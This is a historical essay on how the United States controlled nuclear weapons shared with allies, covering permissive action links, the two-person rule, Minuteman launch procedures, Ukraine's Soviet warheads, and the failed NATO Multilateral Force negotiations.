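Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, thought that the United States gave up exclusive possession as soon as a crew attached an American bomb to an allied aircraft. He proposed legislation that would openly recognise joint possession and let Congress approve each arrangement. The legislation would also authorise the Defense Department to transfer weapons outright to allies, but only after war or hostilities broke out or the president publicly declared a national emergency.

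Holifield told a closed hearing in February 1960 that an American beside a parked aircraft was at least almost as good as a soldier guarding a storage bunker, but that "certainly after the wheels are up" the United States no longer had possession of the weapon. He believed the president had no power to allow this loss of possession before an enemy had fired on allied forces or territory.

The Pentagon and the State Department maintained that the United States kept possession of the bomb while the aircraft was on the ground, because an ally could take it only by force and in breach of an agreement. They added that the president could let the aircraft take off when an attack was imminent. Permission to take off early mattered most for interceptors. The Genie, a nuclear air-to-air rocket that the United States proposed to supply for British fighters, would be useless unless the fighters could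 take off before the first bomb fell. The committee held up the Genie plan in 1959, and it lapsed the next summer for lack of money.

The morning after the February hearing, a New York newspaper carried a well-informed account of it, and reporters questioned President Eisenhower about sharing weapons with allies. Ramey recalled in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that Anderson felt obliged to answer with a statement that afternoon. Anderson reminded the administration that its own witnesses had said in 1958 that no weapon would leave American custody.

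Anderson seems to have had the stronger legal argument, because a lone custodian could offer hardly any resistance. Wiesner, who worked for the next president, told Acheson that the American military had been "operating illegally". He made an exception for the Thors in Britain and the Honest Johns in Turkey, where the procedures seemed to follow the law.

Going back to separate storage would have satisfied the 1958 assurances. Separation makes a quick launch harder, but it may also make theft easier. In a 2005 interview for the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, Agnew objected to Pakistan's practice of keeping warheads apart from missiles because somebody with a pickup truck could drive off with one. In the NATO case, an attacker would at least have had to get past a guarded store.

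### The military's reply

Pentagon officials denied that they were evading the law. They said the programme was meant to let the allies use the weapons in time, so allied forces should be about as ready as American ones. A bomb stored several hours from its aircraft might never leave the ground after a surprise attack.

The Joint Chiefs concluded that the stockpile programme needed no changes. Pender thought their memorandum gave the impression that field units would use the weapons "when and how they see fit", without waiting for the president, according to excerpts that OpEdNews reprinted from the National Security Archive.

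When Kennedy took office, about 500 warheads were already in Europe for allied forces, and he paused new shipments. He let shipments resume in the spring of 1962. The *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) puts the planned total at roughly 1,580 by that July, with most of the new warheads going to air defence and battlefield units. Kennedy temporarily barred new weapons for Turkish strike aircraft and kept the more powerful two-stage weapons off alert aircraft altogether.

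Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, told the committee that the United States had sold its allies the delivery systems and now had to supply the warheads. He conceded that this was the wrong order, but said the United States could not ask the Germans to hold a large part of the front with weaker weapons than their neighbours had. Senator Henry Jackson replied that this was proliferation. He asked why allied strike aircraft could not carry conventional bombs while American squadrons carried the nuclear ones.

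Jackson's objection was a good one. Air defence crews have only minutes to react, so the case for keeping their warheads attached is strong. The case for allied bombers was weaker. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, acknowledged at the same briefing that American forces outside the NATO command could cover the strategic targets. He still favoured arming the allies, largely for political reasons. He feared that NATO would otherwise break up into separate national nuclear forces, a worry that also lay behind proposals for a jointly owned fleet.

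### The State Department tries to find out

American diplomats had negotiated the stockpile agreements and assured the Soviet Union that the United States kept "exclusive custody" of the weapons, but they did not know in detail how custody worked. This hardly mattered while the warheads were in locked bunkers. Philip Farley, the State Department's atomic energy adviser, warned that weapons mounted on foreign aircraft and missiles were different, and that officials could not defend the arrangements to Congress without understanding them. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II* gives his case for asking Norstad to allow visits.

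In the summer of 1960 the department sent a man to see some typical sites. He got only as far as Paris, where Norstad objected to the Americans inspecting NATO bases alone. Late that year the Pentagon sent over Norstad's general regulations, which were not detailed enough to help. The technical agreements arrived on 30 January 1961, after the congressmen had toured the sites. Less than three weeks later General Herbert Loper, the Pentagon's liaison on atomic matters, wrote that the military commanders were responsible for custody overseas, and suggested reconsidering a joint visit the two departments had planned.

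Pender realized that once crews could attach warheads in peacetime, nobody could judge an arrangement properly without seeing the site. He also expected the military to press constantly for small changes that would make the weapons quicker to use. He recommended regular visits and wanted the president to give the State Department responsibility for civilian oversight. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, made no decision on the proposal, but Pender went to Europe in April 1962 as an observer on the tour that visited the German air base.

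### The Jupiters in October 1962

When Kennedy resumed shipments that spring, he ordered that the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey receive coded locks first. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the committee in May that the work could begin that summer and finish by the end of the year or the following autumn. On that schedule, some of the Jupiters probably still had no locks when American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba in October.

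The Jupiters then became part of a secret deal that helped end the crisis. On 27 October the president's brother Robert discussed the deal with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. The Soviet missiles would leave Cuba, and the United States would later withdraw the Jupiters. According to the National Security Archive, American officials who knew about the deal did not fully acknowledge it until Dobrynin described the meeting in 1989. The Italians suspected a deal much earlier, and Henry Kissinger passed their suspicions on to the American embassy.

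The Jupiter missiles in Italy and their bases were formally Italian, and the Italian government had told the public that nobody could fire the missiles without its consent. But Kennedy agreed to remove the Jupiters without asking Italy or Turkey, and Italy's were gone by April 1963.

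## Permissive action links and the two-person rule

A lone American with a pistol could not stop a determined ally from taking a bomb, so officials in Washington looked for a way to leave the weapon on the allied aircraft but keep the power to use it elsewhere. They settled on the permissive action link, or PAL, a lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. Marvin Stern described an early version at Dean Acheson's briefing in February 1961, the month the Holifield report called for locks. According to the State Department record, he said the Pentagon had made arrangements for "raising the threshold of command" in its own strategic forces and could apply the same principles in NATO Europe.

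The officials who studied the nuclear weapons in Europe worried mainly about the allies. According to a summary OpEdNews reprinted, a task force under General Partridge judged the safeguards on American-held weapons adequate but recommended steps to stop anyone from seizing those assigned to allied forces.

### The order of June 1962

Kennedy asked Jerome Wiesner what locks would cost and how soon they could be ready. Wiesner replied in a memorandum of 29 May 1962, included in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four things a lock might do, in order of technical difficulty: stop one deranged individual, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, keep American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or battle, or make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. Existing safeguards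 already dealt with the first, at least in part. Wiesner thought the last would be impossible until engineers could build a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tampered with the lock.

The equipment was fairly simple. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take this lock, so a combination lock would temporarily cover their arming-plug sockets. Crews would keep the plugs for those bombs, and for short-range weapons such as the Honest John, in safes that could destroy their contents.

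Wiesner gave Kennedy five options:

| Option | Weapons covered | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | Option III plus American forces committed to NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
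| V | Option IV plus American forces in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

On 6 June Kennedy chose the widest option in National Security Action Memorandum 160. The archivists whose commentary OpEdNews reprinted suggest that the narrowest option, locking only allied weapons, may have seemed unfair to the allies. It would have shown that Washington distrusted their soldiers.

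Bellovin says the original motive for the locks was control over allies. Wiesner's first three options support him, since they deal only with that. American generals disliked the implication that their own forces needed locks too. They accepted them partly because locks let them place small nuclear weapons near the front in West Germany, where Soviet troops might overrun them. A locked weapon would be less useful to Soviet troops who captured it, and to a desperate American lieutenant without authority to fire it.

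The work went more slowly than Wiesner had hoped. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it top priority that March. In July 1964, a month before the whole programme was due to finish, the Department of Defense (1964) sent McGeorge Bundy a modified schedule with requirements running into 1966. The locks were too heavy for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire. Bellovin found that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974.

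### Who holds the number

How much a lock restricts the use of a weapon depends on how its code is handled. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If circumstances required, commanders could give it to the American custodian, and the weapon would then be as ready, and as poorly controlled, as it had been before the lock was fitted. They could also use one code for many weapons or a different code for each.

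He thought the system could work wherever a commander could receive a launch order, since the number could be sent the same way. But communications in Europe gave reason for doubt. Wiesner had mentioned a four-hour delay at Acheson's briefing, though censors removed the surrounding sentences. American officials also feared that an attack might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorise their use. Keeping the number in Washington makes unauthorised use harder but leaves the force useless if communications fail. Handing it out in a crisis keeps the force usable but makes unauthorised use easier. The lock therefore lets a government adjust the balance between "always" and "never" but doesn't remove the conflict between them.

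The lock brought NATO's dual-key arrangement closer to how it was described. An ally gained no new power, since it could already refuse to fly, but its pilots could no longer take off with a usable bomb without American consent. The United States could now enforce a veto without using armed force.

The same problem arose inside the United States. In January 1969 state National Guards manned more than half of the active air defence units in the continental United States. Guardsmen were not employees of the Department of Defense and so could not legally have custody of the nuclear warheads on their Nike-Hercules missiles. According to the Department of Defense history, a separate federal detachment at each site controlled the arming plug.

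### Codes and categories

In published accounts, the correct code closes a path in the arming system, and without it the weapon stays inert even if someone launches or drops it. Bellovin, who worked from unclassified sources, concedes that he knows nothing definite about the mechanism. The State Department's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) calls the devices "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls". The archive's date is probably a little early, because the document mentions the Department of Energy, which did not exist until 1977. The types in use at about that time were:

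| Type | Code | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | Five digits | Honest John, Nike-Hercules, artillery shells |
| Category A | One four-digit code | Pershing missile |
| Category B | One four-digit code, with a controller in the cockpit | B28, B43 and early B61 bombs |
| Category D | Six codes of six digits, any of which allows arming | Lance missile, some later B61 bombs |

Category D locks let commanders release some weapons without revealing the code for all of them. Later locks also accept separate codes for disarming, testing and changing the key. Category F was the newest type Bellovin knew of in 2004, when codes had six or twelve digits.

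Modern locks also limit guessing by permanently disabling the weapon after too many wrong codes. If a lock accepted six of the million possible six-digit codes and allowed ten guesses, someone guessing at random would have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of opening it. But a frightened crew could also ruin a weapon it had permission to use by entering a garbled code too many times.

### What a lock buys

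A lock delays anyone trying to get round it. Bruce Blair notes in an appendix to *Mad Fiction* (2014), his review of a history of nuclear accidents, that the American government rates every such device by how long it would take to bypass. Blair was a missile launch officer in the early 1970s and later became one of the best-known critics of American launch procedures.

How much that delay helps depends on who can make use of it. If a few rebellious soldiers seized a bomb on a NATO base, a delay of hours might let loyal troops retake or destroy the bomb. But a government that seized the American weapons stored on its territory could have specialists work on the locks for months, and the United States would need some other way to stop it.

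The lock also works only when someone activates it. Blair recalls that crews activated the locks on bombs in storage at American air bases but turned them off when they loaded the bombs onto bombers on alert. The bombs closest to use therefore relied on a different protection, a coded switch in the cockpit that controlled the bomb bay. War on the Rocks warns that once a president has authorised a limited nuclear strike, the danger of unauthorised launches grows because commanders need flexibility to fight.

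### People watching people

According to Bellovin, the United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. The Soviets declined and said they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". Their system divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer.

In addition to locks, the Americans used the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or carry out a critical step alone. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023, amended December 2024) requires at least two authorised people at nearly every operation with a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The German guard at an alert aircraft in 1962 only partly met that standard. He could see an American enter the painted circle, but he had to look away from the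 technical work and could not have judged it.

The rule also covers information. No individual or courier team may hold the combination of codes and devices that would reveal how to enable or launch a weapon. Two people must inspect the seals on the launch equipment whenever the crew changes. Commanders may depart from most safety rules in an emergency, but they may never fire a weapon without an authenticated order, and American custodians must keep a weapon until a valid order lets them pass it to an allied force.

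The Air Force also screens everyone who handles the weapons, through its Personnel Reliability Program. An officer quoted in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* says the program should find people whose problems make them unfit for the work. It is supposed to exclude people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered. The second group would include anyone with serious doubts about killing millions of people, so the screening makes the crews more alike as well as safer.

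NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* describes a 2014 investigation that found eleven missile officers guilty of using drugs and uncovered widespread cheating on monthly exams. The Air Force decertified 92 officers. Cheating is a particular problem for the two-person rule because the rule assumes that colleagues will report each other.

### How a Minuteman crew votes

Minuteman missiles sit in silos on the northern plains of the United States, and crews of two control them from underground centres. A squadron has fifty missiles and five centres. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* gives the sequence at Delta One, a centre in South Dakota that is now a museum:

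1. An alarm sounds, and the crew hears a coded order over the speakers.
2. The two officers check that the order is genuine, then open a small red safe and take out two keys.
3. They strap themselves into their chairs and read the codes aloud to each other.
4. They turn their keys at the same moment. The switches are twelve feet apart, so one person cannot turn both.
5. The missiles launch when a second vote arrives, either from another centre or from an airborne command post.

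The missiles also will not accept a launch command until the crew enables them. One officer told Wiese that this was like cocking a pistol before pulling the trigger. The whole sequence took under five minutes for the older Minuteman II, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*.

The same officer assured Wiese that "One crew can't launch by themselves", but that is true only until a timer runs out. The timer starts if one crew votes to launch and no second vote arrives. Blair explains that when it runs out, the single vote launches the entire squadron unless another crew has cancelled it. Air Force rules set the timer to at least thirty minutes so that the other centres have time to notice and intervene. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command must begin to inhibit it at once, and at least two centres must normally be able to monitor and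 inhibit each missile.

This is a clever answer to the always/never problem. Two crews can launch quickly, while a single crew can launch after a delay if no other centre blocks it. If an attack has destroyed four of the five centres, the crew in the fifth can still carry out the president's order after the delay. If the other centres are intact, a rogue crew can succeed only if all of them fail to block the launch for half an hour. Several centres together can also override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

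These controls do not restrain the president. The crews check each other and the order's authenticity, but it is not their job to judge whether the order is wise. Jacobson (2018) writes in *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate* that no member of the Cabinet can curb the president's authority to order a strike. The locks and votes strengthen that authority by removing everyone else's ability to launch.

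### The eight zeros

Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons in Europe but not the Minuteman missiles in the United States. According to the catalogue entry for the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off a decision on those missiles until they had seen a feasibility report. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later believed he had ensured that the missiles got locks.

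In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described telling McNamara that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, had installed the locks but set them all to 00000000. McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged." When Blair served in a launch centre, his checklist included a step to make sure that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. The command worried less about unauthorised launches than about a code delaying an authorised one.

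Within months, Bellovin (2004) objected in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair had confused two devices. A permissive action link is inside the weapon and stays with it. The Minuteman panel belonged to a use-control system, which governs the launch vehicle, so it would no longer protect a warhead that someone had removed from the missile. Bellovin added that the weapon locks were meant to protect against physical capture, chiefly by allies or an invading army, and had nothing to do with American launch officers.

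Bellovin's technical distinction is right and matters for shared custody, since a partner who holds the whole system can separate its parts. He slightly overstates the history, because Wiesner had listed preventing unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces" as a possible purpose, although he meant forces in Europe. Bellovin did not dispute the zeros, and he thought Blair had been right to warn in 1977 that terrorists might seize a launch centre.

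The Air Force disputed them in January 2014, after the House Armed Services Committee asked about the story. It replied that "A code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used" to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Commonplace Facts (2020) reports that the reply also described a system in which crews need codes that are not stored in their centres.

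Blair (2015) responded by citing the manuals. The June 1973 edition shows a panel with eight thumbwheels and gives their normal setting as 00000000. A crew member turned a switch to enable the missiles, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. The March 1978 edition includes step 16A, in which the crew enters an unlock code before turning the switch. According to the Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, the command had to remove the enabling code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability".

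Blair's case is much stronger than the Air Force's. The Air Force's denial may be literally true if the zeros were only the panel's resting position and the working code was stored elsewhere in the equipment. Even then, the crew could still enable the missiles without receiving anything from outside. Blair's later wording, that crews needed no unlock code before 1977, is easier to defend than his original claim that everyone knew the combination. A crew still needed a second vote or an uninterrupted timer, so the zeros did not let two officers launch whenever they chose.

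The command changed the panels partly to save money. It wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, and so it wanted to let one officer sleep during a shift. A sleeping officer cannot watch a colleague, and the external code made up for the loss of that check. Blair says crews had been napping for years anyway.

The current rules still allow one officer to sleep, but both must stay awake if, for example, the centre's blast door is unsecured. In 2013 crews at two bases left the door open while one officer slept, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*.

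### British submarines

British Trident crews can fire their missiles without an unlocking code from Washington or London, whereas allied pilots carrying American bombs need one from the Americans. Officers must authenticate the prime minister's order together, and several people must act to launch a missile. If an attack has destroyed the government, the commander opens a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which may tell him to retaliate, hold fire or use his own judgement.

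American submarines were once similar. Bellovin writes that their missiles had a use-control system by 1997. Blair reports that a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that hackers could have taken over a transmitter that broadcast launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would no longer act immediately on an unexpected launch order.

The case for leaving the lock off is fairly strong for missiles at sea. No ally guards the submarine and no mob can reach it, so the main danger is the crew. An enemy who knew that the missiles needed a code from London would also have a good reason to destroy London first. But without the lock, Britain has to trust a small group of officers completely, for months, while nobody outside the submarine can stop them.

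### Soviet warheads in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had around 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China had together. The warheads were for 176 long-range missiles and several dozen bombers. Thousands of smaller weapons were there too, but the army moved those to Russia by May 1992.

On 30 December 1991 the leaders of the former Soviet republics agreed at Minsk that the Russian president would decide on any use of the weapons in agreement with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which gave Ukraine a formal veto. But Moscow kept the launch codes and the command system, so Ukraine could not have launched the missiles and had no dependable technical means of blocking a launch ordered from Moscow. Ukraine controlled the land and roads around the silos and increasingly had the loyalty of the troops there,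 so it could probably have disabled some missiles by force, given enough warning.

Ukraine was in a much stronger position than an ordinary host. It had designers and factories that had built Soviet missiles, including one of the two types in its silos. The most often repeated estimate was that it would have needed about twelve to eighteen months to gain operational control, but nobody tested this. Ukraine would also have needed its own command network, new targets for missiles built to reach North America, and a way to maintain warheads that only Russian plants had serviced.

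Ukraine could not fire the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1992, but this would have delayed a government determined to keep them by only a year or so. People who want to play down what Ukraine gave up often say that it never really had nuclear weapons because it could not fire them, which is misleading over a period of several years. Ukraine also faced economic collapse, joint pressure from Washington and Moscow, and the prospect of becoming an outcast soon after independence.

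The delay did give diplomats time to negotiate while Ukraine held the weapons but could not use them. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its power reactors, financial help and security assurances. Russia, the United States and Britain signed the assurances in Budapest that December, and the last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996. Russia broke its assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014, after Ukraine had given up the warheads and the bargaining power that came with them.

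## The Multilateral Force and the Nuclear Planning Group, 1960 to 1968

Coded locks made it safer for the United States to leave nuclear weapons with its allies, but they did not give allies the greater say in nuclear decisions that some wanted. The Multilateral Force was meant to provide that through a fleet of missile ships that several countries would own, pay for and crew together. The allies instead accepted the Nuclear Planning Group, a committee of defence ministers in which the United States shared information and listened to its allies' views.

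### What the fleet was for

By the late 1950s the Soviet Union was building missiles that could reach American cities, and Europeans wondered whether a president would risk those cities to defend theirs. Kustnetsov adds in *The Multilateral Force debates* (2004) that the Suez crisis of 1956 had shown Europeans that Washington would not always back them with nuclear weapons. Britain and France said publicly that a nation was secure only if it had its own nuclear weapons. France tested its first bomb in 1960, and American officials feared that West Germany would be next, perhaps with French help, although West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons.

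In December 1963, Adolfo Alessandrini, Italy's representative at NATO, described the German problem to his foreign minister in *Report from Alessandrini to Saragat concerning the Development of NATO MLF* (Alessandrini, 1963). He wrote that West Germany had become the strongest conventional military power in Europe, so the alliance had to give it some voice in nuclear matters, but giving it weapons of its own would provoke protests in the West as well as in Moscow. He also recalled General Norstad's earlier remedy, which was to spread 600 medium-range missiles across Europe. Several governments, France's above all, would not accept more missiles on land, and a fleet avoided the need for land sites.

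### A jointly owned fleet

In December 1960 Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, offered NATO five submarines with eighty Polaris missiles if the Europeans could agree on a way to manage them. President Kennedy took up the idea the following May but saw no urgent military need for it. The idea revived after he met Macmillan at Nassau, and in early 1963 he sent the diplomat Livingston Merchant to promote it in Europe.

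By then the Americans were moving from submarines to surface ships. According to Alessandrini, they expected Congress to object to foreigners aboard nuclear submarines, worried about putting mixed crews in such cramped and complicated vessels, and thought the submarines would cost too much.

The American paper attached to his report proposed 25 surface ships carrying eight Polaris A-3 missiles each, 200 in all. Members would own and direct the force together through a board with one representative from each country. No country would pay more than 40% of the cost or supply more than 40% of any ship's crew. Each country's share of the crews would normally match its share of the cost.

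The United States would transfer the missiles and warheads to the force on terms to be negotiated. The force would have operational control of them, under custody rules that protected the warhead designs and prevented unauthorised firing. A country that left in the first fifteen years could not claim any of the force's property. If the force dissolved, each member could take back whatever it had supplied, so the United States could recover the warheads.

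American officials wanted no national alternative to the Multilateral Force. In a brief for talks in Rome in February 1963, they told negotiators not to encourage Italy's hopes of putting Polaris missiles on its own cruiser, the *Garibaldi* (National Security Archive, 1963).

The Americans also proposed a trial of mixed crews. The destroyer USS *Biddle*, which the navy soon renamed the *Claude V. Ricketts*, took on its international crew in 1964. West Germany, Britain, Italy, Greece, Turkey and the Netherlands supplied about half of the 336 officers and sailors. The Dutch cabinet joined partly for fear that the project's centre of gravity would otherwise shift to West Germany, according to the Wilson Center's *Meeting Minutes, Council of Ministers of the Netherlands, 'Multilateral Nuclear Force'* (1964). Belgium declined to take part. The ship exercised in the Mediterranean and visited the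 participants' ports until December 1965. The crew worked well together, which was good evidence that sailors from seven countries could run a warship, but the trial did not test whether their governments would agree to fire a nuclear missile.

### Who could fire

The Americans suggested two ways to authorise firing. Either every member would have to agree, or a smaller group that included the United States and other countries named in the charter would decide. Members could review the formula later.

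*A nuclear education*, a study of how the planning group began, mentions a weighted voting formula that Dirk Stikker, NATO's secretary general, proposed in 1961. Under it, NATO could have used nuclear weapons only if West Germany, France and either the United States or Britain voted in favor. Washington would have had no veto, since a British vote could replace the American one. The idea was deeply unpopular. Late in 1964 Britain proposed a fourth formula as part of its alternative to the fleet.

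| Proposal | Who could block firing |
|---|---|
| Stikker's formula, 1961 | West Germany and France; the United States and Britain only together |
| Multilateral Force, unanimous vote | Every member |
| Multilateral Force, smaller group | The United States, and others depending on the charter |
| British proposal, 1964 | The United States, Britain and, if it joined, France; also any country in the mixed-crew part that wanted a veto |

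Unanimity would have made the fleet very unreliable. If each of the eight countries in the talks had the 5% chance of failing to act assumed in the earlier arithmetic of keys, the fleet would have failed to fire about 34% of the time when its owners needed it. The real figure would probably have been higher in a crisis, because the Soviet Union could have stopped a launch by frightening only one of the eight governments into refusing.

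A smaller group would have been quicker, but the allies had to decide who would belong to it. In January 1964 Britain and Italy each proposed a membership rule that would favour itself. Britain wanted membership to depend on having nuclear weapons, while Italy wanted it to depend on how much each country paid, according to the Wilson Center's *Note by Head of MD Cabinet on 10th Meeting of MLF Group* (1964).

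The United States insisted on its veto under either formula. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told British ministers in December 1964 that the country could not belong to a force without a veto, and that it could not let others trigger the Strategic Air Command. If the fleet fired at the Soviet Union, the Soviets would probably strike back at the United States too, so without the veto a European majority could have drawn the United States into a nuclear war.

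But American officials did not want to promise to keep the veto forever. President Johnson set out their position in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964). If the major nations of Europe one day achieved "full political unity", with a central authority able to decide on nuclear use, the members could reconsider the charter. Diplomats called this the European clause. Any change would need every member's approval, so the United States could still have blocked a proposal to end its veto.

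### The case for sharing ownership

George Ball, the State Department's second-ranking official, was one of the force's strongest supporters. He thought West Germany needed equality with the other European powers, and that mixed crews could provide it without creating a German arsenal. Johnson hoped the force would also lead Britain to give up its strategic nuclear weapons and make a separate German nuclear weapons program much less likely.

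The German supporters wanted above all to tie the United States to Europe. Kai-Uwe von Hassel, the defence minister, told McNamara that his government was afraid of its own people, because some Germans would push for more if West Germany had no part in the force. He also feared that the Americans might turn isolationist, and a fleet they had to help pay for and crew would make it harder for them to leave.

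Chancellor Ludwig Erhard favoured the plan, as did Jean Monnet, one of the founders of the European Economic Community. Monnet thought the only alternative to some such arrangement was an independent German nuclear force, according to the Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing*. Alessandrini supported the plan more for Italy's sake. He saw it as a perhaps unique chance for Italy to join the countries that made decisions, and as the best defence against de Gaulle's idea of a directorate of three or four powers, which would probably have left Italy out.

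The case for the fleet was almost entirely political. The Dutch foreign ministry listed six advantages, none of them military, and Alessandrini reported that all the allies doubted the fleet's military value. A political purpose was legitimate, since the fear of a German bomb was itself political. But it meant the project could succeed only by making the allies more united, and by late 1964 it was dividing them.

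### Britain's Atlantic Nuclear Force

Britain's Labour government, elected in October 1964, did not want to join the fleet, but it also did not want the Americans and Germans to form one without Britain. It proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force, set out in the Wilson Center's *Atlantic Nuclear Force Her Majesty's Government Proposal* (1964). Britain would contribute 64 bombers at once and replace them with its Polaris submarines between 1968 and 1970. The United States would contribute as many submarines as Britain, giving the force six or eight in all, with 96 or 128 missiles. Countries without nuclear weapons could join a part of the force with crews of mixed nationality.

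The British submarines and bombers would stay in the force for as long as NATO existed, whereas the Nassau agreement had allowed Britain to withdraw them. The members would own the whole force collectively. They would normally assign it to NATO but keep the ability to use it themselves, so that an ally outside the force could not block its use.

The British argued that building missile ships was the least desirable way to mix crews. They said NATO already had enough weapons to deter the Soviet Union. The ships would add more, require more money and sailors, and create a risk of incidents at sea. Britain would have preferred mixed crews for American Minuteman missiles in the United States. McNamara objected that he was having the missile redesigned and wanted to hide this from the Soviets.

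British and American officials argued about equality with the Germans when they met at the White House on 7 December 1964. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964), Patrick Gordon Walker, the British foreign secretary, said that equality depended on who controlled the weapons, not on who crewed the ships. Ball replied that if Britain stayed out of the mixed crews while everyone else joined, the Germans would be unequal whatever the voting rules were.

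Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, thought that some Germans supported the fleet because they expected the American veto to disappear. Ball and McNamara insisted that responsible Germans understood the veto, and McNamara said he had told von Hassel so categorically. But that March The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF* had reported that von Hassel talked openly of persuading the Americans to give up their special veto once the force existed. So Healey's suspicion was reasonable, even if von Hassel had since accepted the American position.

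Gordon Walker wanted the United States to state clearly that it would keep its veto. Ball refused, because a promise never to give it up would help de Gaulle's supporters, who said the Americans would always dominate Europe. Gordon Walker answered that leaving the question open raised false hopes. Both were right. The European clause attracted Germans who wanted a future European deterrent to the force, but it alarmed everyone who feared such a deterrent.

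### France and the Soviet Union

De Gaulle rejected the offer in January 1963. He believed France needed weapons under its own control, and a fleet with an American veto would leave Europeans dependent on the American president. As an alternative, he invited West Germany to support a French nuclear force with its conventional troops. This would have moved the veto from Washington to Paris, so it had limited appeal for the Germans. Franz Josef Strauss, a former defence minister, preferred it to the American plan, but Erhard turned it down.

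France tolerated German interest in the fleet until October 1964, when an agreement began to look close. France then called German membership an unfriendly act and threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market. Erhard was also under French pressure to accept a common grain price that German farmers disliked, and had promised a decision by 15 December. He tried to keep the two disputes separate, but most observers linked them.

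The Soviet Union objected that the fleet would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. In June 1964 Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, asked the Dutch foreign minister to tell Nikita Khrushchev that the fleet's purpose was to prevent national control of such weapons. The Soviet objection was partly propaganda, but it had some merit, because German officers would learn to operate strategic missiles aimed at the Soviet Union, and the Soviets would have to trust that the United States would never agree to change the charter.

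### The military critics

According to Time, Field Marshal Montgomery told the House of Lords that the plan was "utter and complete poppycock" and that one might as well man a ship with a party of politicians. Experience aboard the *Ricketts* later provided a fair answer to his complaint about the crews. Piet de Jong, the Dutch defence minister, had a better objection. He called the fleet "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable" because the West already had more than enough nuclear weapons and needed the money for conventional forces.

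Critics could object to the voting rules on two opposite grounds. If every member had a veto, the Soviet Union could doubt that the fleet would ever fire. If only the American veto mattered, the Europeans would be paying for weapons that an American president still controlled, as he did all their other American weapons. Supporters could reply that a veto would at least let a European government stop the fleet from firing. But that veto would not have covered the roughly 95% of NATO's nuclear weapons that the United States would have kept outside the force.

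The Spectator (1964) argued that the allies had too little common political purpose to sustain such a force. The talks support this, because joint owners of a weapon need to agree in advance about when to use it, and these governments could not agree on who should vote.

### Johnson stops pressing

Shortly before the British visit, Johnson dropped his deadline for an agreement and decided to stop pressing the Europeans. He had little support at home. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, told him he knew of "not one hardened supporter" in the Senate. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, Bundy also recalled Kennedy's view that the United States should go ahead only if the Europeans really wanted it.

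In a memorandum on 17 December, Johnson ordered American officials not to press for a binding agreement or seem in a hurry. The memorandum was then leaked to the *New York Times*, which made it hard for the fleet's supporters in his administration to ignore the order. The project stayed on the agenda into 1966, but without American pressure neither the fleet nor the British alternative had much chance.

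### Articles I and II

The end of the fleet removed the main obstacle to a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The American draft of August 1965 would have allowed a joint force as long as an existing nuclear power kept its veto. The Soviet draft, a month later, would have barred countries without nuclear weapons from any share in owning, controlling or using them. Senator Robert Kennedy suggested changing the plans for the force to meet Soviet objections. None of the administration's own papers on his other proposals had gone that far, according to a White House memorandum (LBJ Library, 2025).

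In the autumn of 1966 American and Soviet negotiators found wording for the Non-Proliferation Treaty that both could accept. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient. Article II, in the text published by NATO (2000), forbids other states to receive them "from any transferor whatsoever", directly or indirectly, or to make their own.

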